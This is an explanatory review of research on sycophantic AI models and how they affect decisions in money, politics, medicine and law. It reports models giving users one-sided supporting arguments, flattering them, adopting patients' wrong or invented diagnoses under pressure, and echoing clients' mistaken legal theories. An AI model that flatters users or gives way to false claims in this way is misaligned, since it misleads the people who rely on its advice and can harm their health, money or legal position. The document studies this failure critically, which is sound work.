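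The researchers could rule out two other explanations. If people had changed their minds just because the chat gave them longer to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where they spent more time, and it was not. If the chat had merely confused them, they should have made more errors, and they did not. The arguments seem to have mattered most. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the chatbot's effect better than its agreement or flattery did. An assistant that drops the compliments but still leaves out the objections would therefore probably not help much.

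### How far the result carries

The conversations were short, and the chatbot wrote only about 160 words in each. Someone planning a divorce or a business might talk to an assistant for weeks, restating the plan each time, and the simulations described earlier suggest that even a modest bias can do more damage over many rounds. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) note in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that it is still unclear how users' input shapes an assistant's feedback over time, and how this affects the quality of decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann found no change in the effect over ten tasks, but each task covered a new subject.

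The stakes were low, and few people's pride depends much on how they split a budget between two imaginary goods. Participants could also earn a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, so they may have read the chatbot's objections more carefully than people do at home. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects when a decision involves someone's identity or ego.

Two other findings from the study make the result look less fragile. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on inexperience with chatbots. Participants also preferred to consult the chatbot on tasks where they later found it useful, rather than mainly on tasks where it polarised them.

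### Giving away a prize

Maier and colleagues studied a decision about how much to give to charity. There is no correct amount, and people are good at finding reasons to keep their money. An agreeable chatbot might supply more of those reasons.

Participants chose how to divide a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave the charity £25.8, those who talked to another person gave £28.3, and those who had no advice gave £30.4. None of the differences was statistically significant.

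That result is only weak evidence that the AI had no effect. Gifts were £4.6 lower with the AI than with no advice, with a margin of error from about £10 lower to £1 higher. The difference is about 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. With around 140 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of £8 but missed one of £4. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the observed one would have required about 430 people in each group. In the paper's own Bayesian analysis, the results were only 2.4 times as likely if the AI made no difference as if it made some.

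Even if the £4.6 difference is real, sycophancy may not have caused it. People who talked to an adviser had to state a preliminary amount, while those without advice did not, and that could have affected what they gave. On average, the AI suggested amounts well above what people gave. A smaller gift is also not necessarily a worse decision for the giver, though the charity receives less.

The comparison with human advisers is more informative, because both groups stated a preliminary amount. After adjusting for that amount, the researchers again found no significant difference in people's decisions, even though the AI affirmed their plans far more often than the human advisers did. The evidence for no effect was somewhat stronger in this comparison, at about four to one.

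### Political opinions and self-image

Agreeable assistants look worse when people discuss politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. People held more extreme views, and were more certain of them, after a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot. Both extremity and certainty fell after a conversation with a disagreeable one.

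The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A few minutes of agreement about politics gives people no new information about their own empathy. The higher self-ratings are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than greater certainty about a political opinion would be, since that certainty could come from hearing a good argument.

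Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This agrees with what Conlon and Schwardmann found about the selection of arguments, although the two teams studied very different subjects.

But the experiments provide little evidence about ordinary assistants. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models that Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on political attitudes, though the explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable versions sometimes did. A change in attitude also may not change a decision, since someone whose support for a policy hardens after a chat may vote exactly as before.

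Naveed and Fain found weaker signs of the same pattern in discussions of subjects such as a four-day working week. People's opinions moved further from neutral in 28% of discussions with the ordinary version of the model and in 19% with the version that put accuracy first. Naveed and Fain did not report a statistical test of that difference, and people changed their ratings about equally often with every version.

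The email task came closer to measuring the quality of what people produced. About 200 people drafted two complaints, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. A separate AI model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback. The average score rose by about 0.3 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions. People who used the accurate version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails were not noticeably better. The task may have been too easy to show a difference. Nobody revised without AI, so some of the improvement could have come just from writing a second draft.

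Li, Pan and colleagues studied this question in *Does Sycophancy Change Decisions?* (2026). According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, sycophantic replies significantly shifted the choices people made with an AI's help. Naveed and Fain cite the paper among studies in which the effects of agreement depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed it. Like the difference between Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots, the result supports the premise that an assistant's tendency to agree changes people's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the new choices were worse.

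In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, a study of moral reasoning, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) concluded that there is a trade-off between confidence and competence, so an assistant has to offer some resistance to help people deliberate well.

### Worse than what?

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because some researchers compared an agreeable assistant with no adviser, while others compared it with a franker assistant.

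| Study | Agreeable assistant compared with | Outcome | Stakes | Effect of the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No adviser | 30 kinds of choice | A few dollars, or hypothetical | Gap narrowed by 0.22 SD; errors fell by 0.12 SD |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | No adviser | Same | Same | Gap narrowed by 0.03 SD, not significant |
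| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Same | Same | Gap wider by 0.18 SD |
| Maier and colleagues | No adviser | Gift to charity | Chance of winning £97 | £4.6 less (0.19 SD), not significant |
| Maier and colleagues | Human adviser | Gift to charity | Chance of winning £97 | £2.5 less (0.11 SD), not significant |
| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable chatbot | Political attitudes | Opinions only | More extreme and more certain |
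| Naveed and Fain, ordinary version | Version that put accuracy first | Quality of an email | Practice task | 0.03 points lower out of 5, not significant |
| Batista and Griffiths, default chatbot | Chatbot showing random examples | Finding a number rule | Abstract puzzle | One-fifth as many people found the rule |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving chatbot | Views of a personal conflict | Personal relationships | More certain of being right |

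In the table, the agreeable assistant either helped or made no detectable difference compared with no adviser, but it usually did worse than a franker or more challenging assistant. These results are compatible because even a reply that leans towards the user normally contains something useful, and a franker reply contains more.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the measured effect of a more sycophantic chatbot depended on what it was compared with. It had no significant effect on the gap between the two sides compared with no chat, but compared with the ordinary chatbot, it undid most of the movement that the advice would otherwise have caused. A researcher who made only the first comparison would have concluded that the extra sycophancy was harmless, and one who made only the second would have concluded that it distorted people's choices.

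The experiment didn't include an even-handed chatbot, but the results give a rough estimate of the effect one would have had. Across tasks and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing of the gap. The ordinary chatbot's share of supporting arguments was 12 points above an even split, so an even-handed one might have narrowed the gap by a further 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.35 in total. On this estimate, sycophancy reduced the narrowing by over a third compared with balanced advice. The estimate assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond most of the data, and more narrowing doesn't always mean a better decision.

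The choice of comparison chatbot doesn't fully explain why the results differ. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people's views became more extreme than they had been before talking to a sycophantic chatbot, not just more extreme than the views of people who had talked to a disagreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot had no such effect on choices. People may become entrenched more easily when the subject is politics, or when no money depends on the answer. The chatbots may also have differed in how one-sided their facts were. Testing the same chatbots on both political and financial questions could separate these explanations.

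The relevant comparison depends on the decision. The first group of results, which are mostly reassuring, applies to someone choosing between an assistant and no advice. The second applies to a company deciding how to train its assistant, because its users will get advice either way and the company can choose how frank that advice is.

The reassuring results apply to the nurse only if she would otherwise have asked nobody. If she used the assistant instead of asking a friend who knew about cars, comparing it with no adviser would make it look better than it was. Of these experiments, only the one by Maier and colleagues compared an AI with a human adviser on a real decision, and those advisers were strangers.

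## What happens in medicine?

Medicine allows a stricter test of agreeable assistants than charitable giving or political opinions do, because many medical questions have a known answer and a wrong one can injure somebody. An assistant could cause harm by agreeing with a patient's mistaken theory about their illness, or by endorsing a doctor's first diagnosis when asked for a second opinion that should have questioned it. Most research on patients tests AI models without human participants. Most research on doctors involves real doctors, but it tests how they respond to wrong advice from a machine rather than to a machine that agrees with their own mistakes.

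### Patients who bring their own diagnosis

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, rewritten so that the patient describes the symptoms. Each model ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a different diagnosis without adding any symptom or test result. Because the medical evidence had not changed, the researchers counted any move towards the patient's claim as sycophancy.

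They varied how wrong the patient was. The patient could suggest a plausible alternative to the correct diagnosis, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". They also varied how the patient argued. One patient had read frightening things online, one could not face a serious diagnosis, one quoted other AI systems, and one claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing. Two other patients, included for comparison, named no disease. One asked practical questions and the other only expressed doubt.

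By the end, the model had adopted the patient's diagnosis as its leading one in 23.2% of conversations, or 32.1% when the patient's claim was a plausible rival. The patient with the supposedly rare disease persuaded the model 43% of the time, compared with 13% to 22% for the other three. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model switched to a diagnosis other than the patient's, so its leading diagnosis changed in 42.7% of conversations overall.

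That larger figure is a poor measure of agreement. The patient who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations, more often than most of the patients who named a disease. This suggests that the models were often abandoning their first answer rather than adopting the patient's theory. Some first answers were also wrong, especially on the 864 harder cases, so a change was not always a loss. The 527 exam-style cases show the harm more clearly. When the patient pushed a plausible alternative diagnosis on those, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points.

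Within the same family, larger models changed their leading diagnosis less often, but family mattered more than size. When the conversation was about a plausible rival diagnosis, Llama-3.3-70B changed its leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 80%, but Qwen3.5-9B, also small, did so in only 40%. Medical training also helped. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma with extra medical training, changed its diagnosis in 48% of these conversations, compared with 79% for the ordinary version, though it still accepted invented diseases about a quarter of the time.

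The results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna matter most for the public because these were the free models in Claude and ChatGPT at the time of the tests. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a plausible rival in 10.7% of conversations and never adopted an invented disease. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a rival in 15.7% and an invented disease in 2.8%. Both still lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam-style cases, roughly as much as the best of the other models.

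Unlike these simulated patients, few real patients describe their symptoms in the detail of an exam question, and few would insist on a diagnosis of "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". The simulated patients also mentioned other AI systems or trusted people who supported their view. A careful doctor might reasonably give that some weight, but it does not excuse the models' answers about the invented diseases. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which could make the results look worse or better than in ordinary use.

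A patient can also mislead an assistant by giving a one-sided account. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who stressed whatever fitted a mistaken self-diagnosis and played down the rest. Six older models questioned these patients for three rounds and then chose among four answers. Compared with consultations with unbiased patients, accuracy fell from 82% to 74% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 25%, no better than guessing, for GPT-3.5.

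When the researchers gave the same transcripts to a separate reasoning model, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of the six models. So despite the slanted story, the transcripts still contained most of the facts needed for a diagnosis, and the models that had talked to the patient had used them poorly. Some of the gain probably came from the reasoning model being better at diagnosis.

### How much has changed since the early tests?

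An earlier experiment produced more extreme results. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write misleading statements about pairs of drug names that refer to the same drug. One such request might be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Earlier tests had shown that they could match the names almost perfectly, so the failure can't have come from not knowing that the drugs were the same.

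The problem was also fairly easy to fix. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why. After training on 300 examples of refusals, GPT-4o-mini rejected 100% of misleading requests about a new set of cancer drugs, up from 12%, but it also turned down 5 of 20 reasonable requests.

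Those models are now several generations old. The two consumer models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested almost never accepted an invented disease. This suggests the crudest kind of compliance has become rare in such products, although the two experiments used different tasks. Models clearly still back down under pressure.

How often a model accepts a user's false claim depends heavily on the question. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models on 500 factual medical questions and recorded 1.2 million replies. When a user contradicted a correct answer with a false claim, the models switched to that claim 7% of the time. When the user included the false claim in the original question, they endorsed it 2.5% of the time. SycEval, the earlier benchmark, found a higher rate when the claim was in the original question, so it is unclear which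 situation is riskier in general.

These rates are far below the 23% for diagnoses. The questions came from US National Institutes of Health websites and had settled answers, whereas a diagnosis leaves more room for doubt. The user also objected only once instead of three times. The best of the five models gave way in 0.4% of cases and the worst in 14%.

When users contradicted an answer, models gave way 8.7% of the time if the user cited no source and 5.7% of the time if the user cited fictitious guidelines, apparently because the models examined the guidelines more critically. Ordinary patients mostly cite no source. Giving the model the correct answer in advance reduced the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, which again suggests a cause other than a lack of information.

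### A patient who is sure it is heartburn

Suppose a 58-year-old man tells an assistant that he has a burning pain in his chest, is sure it is heartburn, and wants to know which antacid works fastest. He is probably right, but a heart attack can feel much the same. The assistant would help him most by asking whether the pain spreads to his arm or jaw and whether he is sweating or short of breath, and by telling him to call an ambulance if so. If it only recommends an antacid, it answers his question accurately but leaves out the warning he most needs.

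A hypothetical example shows why this failure is easy to miss. If 1,000 people sent the same message and 20 of them had a heart problem, an assistant that agreed with everyone would be right about 980 of them and score 98% for diagnostic accuracy.

Suppose a franker assistant tells all 1,000 to get checked urgently, and everyone replies that it is only heartburn. If the assistant gives way to 15% of them, a rate within the range Manoranjan and colleagues found for most of their simulated patients, 3 of the 20 people with a heart problem lose their warning. About 147 people with heartburn are spared an unnecessary trip to hospital. If everyone follows the final advice, giving way does net harm only when missing a heart problem is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. That is very likely true of a heart attack, but it would not be true of many milder conditions, where giving way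 might do some good by preventing unnecessary trips.

Agreement does much less harm when the patient fears the worst. Someone who mistakes heartburn for a heart attack, and whose assistant agrees, loses an evening and has some tests. Published rates of sycophancy count this the same as agreeing that a heart attack is heartburn, so they don't measure harm. The greater concern is patients who want a milder diagnosis, like the frightened patient in the simulation.

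The harm also depends on who else will look at the problem. In an emergency department, staff will usually record the man's heartbeat and test his blood whatever he believes, so an assistant that agrees with him there changes little. At home late in the evening, he may take the antacid and go to bed, and nobody will check his decision until morning. An assistant's failure to object does the most damage in a first conversation like this, before he has decided whether to involve anyone else.

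### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best-known figures on doctors come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

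| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from the help correct suggestions gave, so the table doesn't show how much worse radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done unaided. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than that of systems hospitals use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. Even so, the experiment leaves little doubt that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists.

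The radiology study does not test agreement, because the suggestions were unrelated to what the radiologist already thought. A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues doesn't test it either. In that trial, 44 doctors worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The training evidently didn't make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

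Doctors seem to be misled about as easily by people as by AI, and those who don't consult an AI assistant may instead get wrong advice from a colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system with realistic errors. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. The AI made them more accurate overall, but in the 7% of assessments mentioned earlier, they abandoned a correct judgement because of its estimate. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger, because people in a hurry relied more on the AI, but it did not make these reversals more common.

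A small eye-tracking study is closer to the problem of an assistant that fails to object. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They apparently took the absence of a prompt as reassurance, as the man with chest pain might. Unlike an agreeable assistant, though, the AI did not respond to the readers' opinions, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of cancers that it missed.

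### Does it matter who gives an opinion first?

An assistant can endorse a doctor's first diagnosis only if the doctor has shared it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to one of two ways of working with a customised GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion on each written case before receiving the doctor's diagnosis. In the other, doctors reached their own diagnoses using ordinary references, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then read its opinion.

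The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written, but its analysis often moved towards the doctor's opinion. In 14 of 29 sampled cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. This happened in only 1 of 29 cases when the AI had not seen the doctor's answers.

Ping and colleagues also found that when users contradicted a correct answer, the model gave way 9% of the time to those who said they were doctors and 5% of the time to laypeople. These users were always wrong about the answer, though deferring to doctors is often sensible. An assistant may be least likely to object to the people whose decisions affect the most patients.

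Yet the doctors whom Everett and colleagues studied did better with an AI whose opinions leaned towards their own than with no AI. Their average score rose from 75% to 82% after they read its opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient's treatment, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI offered five possible diagnoses, so it could repeat the doctor's three and still add two others. No group revised its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

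Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, not significantly higher than 82%, but they scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. This could be because the AI has more to add when it hasn't seen the doctor's answer. Doctors could also have copied more from the AI when its answer came first. That would have helped them here, because the AI scored 87% on its own, but it would have hurt them with a less accurate AI. Whichever answers second is more likely to anchor on the other's answer, so the better order depends partly on which is more often right.

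### Which of these studies test agreement?

| Study | What the researchers tested | People took part? | Agreement or wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoranjan and colleagues | Patient insists on a wrong diagnosis | No | Agreement |
| Zuo and colleagues | Patient slants the story | No | Agreement |
| Ping and colleagues | User makes a false claim | No | Agreement |
| Chen and colleagues | User makes an illogical request | No | Agreement |
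| Everett and colleagues | AI sees or does not see the doctor's answer | Yes | Partly agreement |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Scripted suggestions, some wrong | Yes | Wrong advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted errors in the AI's suggestions | Yes | Wrong advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Real AI system makes errors | Yes | Wrong advice |
| Eye-tracking study of breast screening | AI fails to mark a cancer | Yes | Missing warning |

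The four studies that clearly test agreement show how models behave, but none measures what a patient or doctor would then do. The studies with people mostly show how they respond to errors that don't depend on what they already thought. Combining the two sets of findings therefore doesn't establish that doctors follow models that agree with their mistakes. Neither the rate of negative consultations nor the drop from 80% to 20% can show how often doctors keep a wrong diagnosis because an AI approved it.

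Everett and colleagues came closest to covering both halves, but they could not isolate the effect of agreement, because changing the order altered what information the doctors had as well as what the AI had. A cleaner experiment would give all doctors the AI's second opinion after they had committed to an answer, and vary only whether the AI had been given that answer.

### Trials in which AI helped

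Doctors make many mistakes when they don't use AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million American adults in outpatient care each year. An assistant that sometimes approves an error may still be an improvement if it catches others.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI clearly helped medical students. The researchers gave 68 students three written cases of joint and immune disease. Students with access to GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those using only books and websites. The students with GPT-4o also did slightly better than the AI alone.

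In one of the three cases, though, students did worse after using the AI. The patient was a woman of 20 with rheumatoid arthritis, which about 74% of the students in the AI group recognised before they consulted it. The AI usually suggested juvenile arthritis, a disease that starts in childhood. Afterwards only 53% had the right answer, and 38% chose juvenile arthritis, which only one student had chosen before. Two students avoided the mistake by asking the AI about the age limit for the juvenile form. The students' confidence rose after using the AI, but it no longer predicted whether they were right. In the calorie experiments, agreement similarly raised confidence but not accuracy.

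More experienced doctors have gained less consistently. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that trial, used the same cases and scoring but got their larger gains with a version designed for collaboration. The design may explain the difference, but Everett's participants also had more experience with AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone, and described the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

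The strongest evidence of benefit comes from systems that examine images. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These systems mark suspicious areas without receiving the radiologist's opinion, so they can't adjust their findings to agree with it. Their success shows that AI can improve medical decisions, but it is weak evidence about conversational assistants.

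Working doctors may also be harder to influence than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which took their history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations were 29% shorter with patients who had used the chatbot on their own, and those patients found it easier to communicate with their doctor.

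The researchers then checked whether the chatbot had changed the specialists' decisions. They trained a program to tell from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results suggest that the specialists did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but a mistake in one consultation in a hundred would hardly affect a comparison of this kind. The specialists spent only about 15 seconds on each report and then questioned the patient themselves, the kind of independent check that the man with chest pain lacked.

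### What happened to patients' health?

Evidence on patients' health is much scarcer than evidence on diagnoses. *Nature Medicine* published one of the first randomised trials in June 2026. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from the British research centre NIHR Birmingham BRC, reports that a generative AI tool for frontline clinicians was safe and improved their decisions, but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Better decisions may take longer to affect health, or may have concerned problems that would have cleared up anyway. For the same reasons, harm from slightly worse decisions could also go unnoticed in a trial of that length.

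The Swedish screening trial followed women for longer. Among those screened with AI support, 1.55 per 1,000 had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 under standard screening. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes a substantial increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial did not measure deaths.

In a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the mix of patients could account for some of the decline. If the decline is real, relying on AI may in the longer term weaken the skills doctors need to catch its mistakes.

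None of these trials compared a more agreeable assistant with a franker one, so they can't show how agreeableness itself affects health. Measuring that effect outside a trial would require linking conversations to health records.

Manoranjan and colleagues open their paper with a death reported in the *New York Times*. In 2025, after consulting an AI, Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, came to believe he had a rare complication that the treatment recommended by his cancer specialist would make worse. His son contacted two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and both contradicted it. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late. The paper presents this as a case of an AI reinforcing a patient's belief, but it is hard to tell from the summary how far the AI agreed with an idea Riley already had and how far it gave him the idea. Either way, Riley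 had the usual safeguards, but the objections of his specialist, his son and two experts did not change his mind in time.

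## What happens in law and management?

A client's account of a legal dispute is one-sided for ordinary reasons. People remember the other party's actions better than their own. They don't know which facts matter in law, and shame or fear may stop them from mentioning some that do. Unlike a patient, a client also has an opponent, who will bring up whatever the account leaves out.

Suppose the nurse's gearbox fails in the second month, and she asks an assistant whether she can make her colleague pay. She says he told her the car was in great shape. In England a private seller's main duty is to describe the car accurately, so her claim depends on exactly what he said, whether he knew about a fault, and what she can prove. A solicitor would ask to see the advert and their messages before giving an opinion. An assistant that accepted her account could write her a confident letter demanding £1,500,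 and the colleague might reply with an earlier message warning her that the gears were stiff.

Lawyers test a client's story early because the other side will test it later, when a mistake does more damage. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires anyone who files a claim to first make a good-faith inquiry into the facts and the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) points out that the rule also binds people who represent themselves, though courts often allow them some latitude. Someone who represents herself and relies on an AI assistant therefore has a duty to check her own story, but the assistant may not help her do it.

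### Do models test the client's story?

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this part of a lawyer's job. Twenty-five legal experts took 461 published court decisions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts, and wrote two versions of the facts in each. One gave a party's beliefs in everyday language, and the other gave the court's findings. An average case contained 12 facts, about 69% of them disputed.

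A language model then played the client, knowing only the client's version. The model being tested could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo on the case. A panel of three other models graded the conversation and the memo against the court's version. On a sample of 422 items, the panel's grades matched those of legal experts 95.5% of the time.

| Model | Facts covered in the memo | Necessary questions asked | Facts handled correctly | Legal issues resolved |
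|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 39.9% | 51.8% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.0% | 35.5% | 53.1% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.0% | 35.9% | 48.2% | 34.8% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the 26 models. Zhang and colleagues look for sycophancy in the gap between the first and third columns, where a memo includes a fact but doesn't correct the client's view of it. In one dispute over performance pay, the client believed the employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the conversation supported everything in its memo. But it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues, because it followed the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. The memo was misleading overall even though each sentence was accurate, like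 the reply the nurse got before she bought the car.

Misunderstanding the law or organising the facts badly also contributes to the gap, so it isn't a rate of sycophancy. The models also did more than repeat what the client told them. GPT-5.5 handled 58% of the facts correctly, while a memo that left all the client's beliefs unchanged would probably have handled only the undisputed facts correctly, about 31% of the total.

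Zhang and colleagues replayed every case with clients who were cooperative, dependent, withdrawn or adversarial. The models did almost as well with adversarial clients as with cooperative ones, and clearly worse with clients who deferred to them or said little. If the models' main problem were giving way under pressure, as many did with insistent patients, they should have done worst with the adversarial clients. Clients who don't know what matters need an adviser to ask them, so too few questions may be a bigger problem here than too much agreement, though the result for the client is similar.

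A better test would use both parties' accounts of each dispute, as the ELEPHANT benchmark does with personal quarrels. Zhang and colleagues ran each case from one side only. Their ranking also includes no human lawyers, so it can't show whether a hurried solicitor would have done better.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

If assistants encourage people to believe in weak claims, some of those claims should end up in court. American federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, and two research projects have used these records to look for changes since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

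*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs representing themselves ("pro se") filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT and 16.94% afterwards, with the share reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the period. The average number of these cases per quarter rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell by 3%.

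To estimate how many of these plaintiffs had used AI, Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The method flags a complaint if its sentences are unusually even in length, its vocabulary is varied, and it contains many words that AI models overuse. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also met these criteria, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. That left 13.9% of recent complaints, excluding those written on standard court forms.

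| Recent complaints not written on court forms | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Closed cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Closed cases that the court dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Judgments that the plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is not reliable evidence, because the AI-flagged group had only 47 judgments and plaintiffs won about three of them. The difference in dismissals is probably real, but many recent cases are still open, and it may shrink as they close because the first cases to close are often quick dismissals.

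Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in a larger set of more than 4.5 million cases. The share with a self-represented party had stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs. To avoid favouring cases that close quickly, they compared only outcomes within 180 days of filing. Dismissals rose from about 60% of outcomes to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13%. Plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers won less than 1% of the time in both periods.

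Shah and Levy's conclusion that the quality of cases hasn't noticeably changed fits with Cohen-Sasson's finding on dismissals better than it first appears to. AI-flagged complaints made up about 18% of the closed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, and courts dismissed them 7.5 percentage points more often. Even if AI caused that whole difference, it would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to see among all self-represented cases.

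Neither project measured whether complaints had become easier to understand, but some judges think they have. Kim (2026) interviewed Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, for *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*. She generally finds arguments written with AI easier to follow than those people write alone, even though some contain invented citations.

### Weak suits or real claims?

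Sycophancy could explain part of this pattern. Cohen-Sasson suggests that an assistant that validates a user's view of a dispute may make a marginal claim seem stronger than it is, so that filing feels justified as well as easy. Kim describes a case that looks like this, in which a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop asked for $700,000, far more than the claim was worth. The judge, Allison Goddard, asked whether the figure had come from ChatGPT, and the plaintiff mumbled "Well …". Goddard then explained the law and suggested a lower amount. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. OpenAI has asked the court to throw out the case, arguing that ChatGPT does not practise law.

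Neither story proves sycophancy. ChatGPT may have been wrong about how much a claim for a fall in a shop is worth. To find out, someone would have to ask it the same question on the shop's behalf and see whether it gave a lower figure.

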